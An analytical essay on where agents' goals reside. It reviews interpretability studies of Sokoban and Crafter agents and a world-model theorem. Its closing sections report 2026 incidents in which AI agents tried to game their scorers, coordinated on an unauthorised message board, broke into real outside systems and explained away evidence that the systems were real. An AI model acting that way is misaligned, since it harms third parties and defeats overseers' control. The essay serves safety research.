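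A milder version of the idea starts from people's models of themselves. What someone wants on reflection can be more consistent than what they want from moment to moment. The commenter suggests that if acting on the reflective view is usually rewarded, the value function may come to rely on it, and in unfamiliar situations that view could then lead to any choice. Byrnes replies that the same value function evaluates thoughts about oneself and every other thought. "Me lying in bed" and "the feel of the pillow" are different thoughts, so one can appeal while the other doesn't, but past rewards determine the value of both.

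To settle the dispute, an experimenter would have to change either the agent's explicit belief about its goal or its value function, and leave the other alone. Watching the agent's choices would not be enough, because both sides expect a capable agent to choose the plan with the best calculated result. Suppose the gem agent's world model includes the belief "my goal is to collect gems", and the experimenter changes "gems" to "pearls" in that belief but does not change the value function. If the agent sets out for pearls and keeps collecting them without reward, the explicit belief controls its choices. If it ignores the pearls, or gives up after a few unrewarded trips, the value function controls them. The opposite test would remove the value function's weight on gems and leave the belief in place.

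No published experiment seems to have done this with a planning agent, but researchers have edited plans inside a network that has no separate planner.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Thinking ahead helps in this game because a wrong push can make it impossible to get every box onto a target. The agent has no built-in world model or search procedure. It is a recurrent network that keeps an internal state from one step to the next and updates it three times before each move.

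For each square of the 8-by-8 board, the researchers tried to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that took the 32 numbers one layer of the network stores for a square and chose among up, down, left, right and never. These probes predicted the agent's later behaviour far better than probes that received only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

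The routes also improved with time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra internal updates. The network seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some examples, it replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one that worked.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the internal state at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after these edits, compared with edits that used random patterns of similar size.

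| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random patterns | Route of a box | Same, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, but the gap is large in most rows. This is good evidence that the stored routes guide the agent's moves. The routes also appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra time.

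The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, because it rested mainly on examples of routes that changed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism found in a similar Sokoban network. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. As these connections extend a route, obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along it and erase its last few steps. Another route can then replace it.

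This network evaluates its plans as it forms them, with no separate value function to score them when it acts. But it evaluates only whether a route will work, which Byrnes treats as the world model's job. The goal never varies, since every search starts from boxes and targets. The results therefore support the commenter's claim that the plan-generating part can do much of the evaluating, but they don't show that it can acquire goals of its own.

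Unlike a model-free agent that only stores action values, a recurrent network of this kind might work out that it needs the key if its training included many puzzles with keys. Bush and colleagues found similar planning in a different type of network and in Mini PacMan, but left open whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### What a Crafter critic has learned

Value functions can also do some of what a world model does. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined the critic of a model-free agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials and makes tools to reach better materials, and finally diamonds. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in a game, and it gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health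 gained or lost.

The researchers changed one detail in the critic's input and recorded how its value estimate changed. A player can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. If the critic had merely linked diamonds with reward, a diamond would raise the estimate with or without the pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 situations, the critic valued having both the diamond and the pickaxe more than having either one or neither. A similar test for iron, which needs a stone pickaxe, succeeded 87.7% of the time, and the critic valued a ripe plant above an unripe one 99.3% of the time. Nearby water usually added the most value when the player was both low on health and short of water (82% of cases), and the same was true of food (83%).

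The tests by Naderi and colleagues show that the critic has learned which combinations lead to reward, but not that it could work out the value of a new one. They took the diamond, iron and plant situations from the moment just before a successful collection, which the agent had experienced many times in training, so ordinary temporal-difference learning could have taught the critic each combination. Their conclusion that the critic contains an implicit world model is therefore generous. Still, an agent without a world model needs a critic that can detect when a diamond is out of reach, because no other part will predict it.

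The critic also uses a full inventory as a shortcut for judging that the game is nearly over, because a player carrying more tools usually has fewer first-time rewards left. When the researchers swapped inventories between early and late scenes, the late inventory lowered the critic's value estimate for both scenes in 89% of pairs. A player that started with a full set of tools would have every reward still to earn and better means of earning them, but the critic would probably rate its position below that of a player with nothing. Like the CoinRun critic's valuing of the wall, this estimate fits past rewards but misjudges a new situation.

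The agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Dying there carries no penalty, while losing all nine points of health reduces the reward by up to 0.9. In nearly all of these cases, the agent was almost out of food, water or energy, so it would soon have lost health. Because future rewards are discounted, even a temporary loss of health counts against staying alive. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, losing a point now and regaining it 20 steps later changes the return by $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20} = -0.018$. A penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour, and the agent then collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

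This is an exception to the usual expectation that agents will try to keep running. Continued operation is useful only to an agent that expects more gains than losses from it.

### A theorem about world models, but not about goals

The Sokoban and Crafter studies each concern a few networks, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in a given environment. The agent receives a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability $p$, this agent must achieve it with probability at least $(1-\delta)p$.

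Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then reconstruct the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another state. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a worn key opens a door 90% of the time. The agent can aim either for the key to work more than $k$ times in 100 attempts or for it to work at most $k$ times. A nearly perfect agent picks the first goal when $k$ is below 90 and the second when $k$ is 90 or more. An observer can infer the probability from where the agent switches, even if no part of the agent represents it explicitly.

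For this key and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.14 when $n = 11$, 0.045 when $n = 101$ and 0.014 when $n = 1{,}001$. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must encode the probability to within 0.042 if it can handle 1,001 subgoals. In tests on a small random environment, the method worked well even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

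A second theorem shows that this does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results, because their choices need not contain any information about these probabilities. The main proof also assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully. Richens and colleagues note that the proof shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

The theorem is even less informative about values, because every goal comes from outside the agent and the method needs to know that goal to recover the model. Without instructions, two agents with the same model could use it for opposite purposes. The result supports the commenter's view that capable agents hold much knowledge outside any value function, but not the further claim that their goals are there too.

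### Language models that act

Most language-model agents have no separate critic. They write out their reasoning, choose an action such as running a program, read the result and continue. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) makes evaluation explicit by training a single language model to predict what a plan would lead to and assess the predicted result before acting. The model has no separate simulator and no extra output for value.

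The commenter's picture fits such an agent better than it fits a brain, because the agent can write its estimates of a plan's success as sentences in its reasoning. It is harder to identify what makes the agent act on those sentences. Its preferences could come from its instructions, from the human text that the model first learned to predict, or from later reinforcement learning.

Byrnes gives two reasons in *“Behaviorist” RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* why his warnings about planning agents apply less to language models trained on human ratings. First, most of these models' ability comes from pretraining, the initial training to predict text. Training on ratings makes them more polite and relevant but adds little ability. Too much of it produces harmless nonsense, such as one word repeated, so developers limit how much it can change the model. The human brain, by contrast, uses reinforcement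 learning to find unusual plans that work the first time. Second, the ratings reward what people approve of in the short term, which gives the model less reason to pursue power over a long period.

Both reasons weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Byrnes notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He expects further training to dilute the good behaviour learned from human text, and he thinks developers may give up short-term rewards to make models more capable. Writing in 2025, he still thought most of the models' competence came from pretraining. He thinks the full argument would apply to a model whose competence came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

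### Unplanned means in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

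Many of the agents had tasks impossible to complete in the required way, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

The break-in was several steps removed from the assigned goal. It might help the agents understand the scorer, which might help them fool it, which would get them a pass. Agents with many different tasks settled on the same means, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, although they were all pursuing the same kind of result. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that gathered information for the others. That doesn't look like pursuing an individual score, but the agents that organised these experiments often recruited ones that had little left to lose.

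In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and used biased reasoning to explain away signs that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task. In one case, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test prevented it from stopping. It went on to attack systems outside the exercise, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

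Anthropic also replayed parts of these incidents with altered evidence, which resembles the experiment proposed above for the gem agent. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the replays, its choice of plan depended on permission much more than on evidence that the target was real, which barely affected it. It acted against the target about 69% of the time when the evidence was unaltered and about 67% of the time when shown that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, mostly reading without changing anything, and an explicit instruction not to touch the system lowered it to zero.

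Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Its statements about a simulation may have been a justification for what it was already inclined to do. So an evaluation written into an agent's reasoning doesn't always determine the action, which weakens the case for finding an agent's goals by reading its explicit estimates.

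### Whether training had rewarded those steps

Nobody had rewarded these agents for breaking into these particular companies, so the attacks were new as whole plans, but it is much less clear that the individual steps were new. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught agents to cooperate in some situations. If runs that used such boards scored well, training could have reinforced part of the behaviour directly. It might also have reinforced something more general, such as persistence or getting around obstacles, and the models could have worked out the rest. The steps could also have come from pretraining, since human writing contains many accounts of people breaking rules to reach a goal.

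The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. Anthropic examined its training and found no single cause of the biased reasoning. The reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against direct reinforcement. This finding covers how the models interpreted evidence, not their willingness to take reckless steps. Anthropic also found that adding training designed to improve the models' conduct reduced the bias, so later training can change it even if reward didn't create it.

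A more direct test would be to give the same impossible task, in a properly sealed simulation, to versions of one model saved before and during reinforcement learning. If the early version took similar steps whenever it was able to, the behaviour would not depend on reward. If the steps became common only after training runs in which similar steps had scored well, reinforcement would be the likelier explanation. Researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes, because the early version might be too weak to finish the steps.
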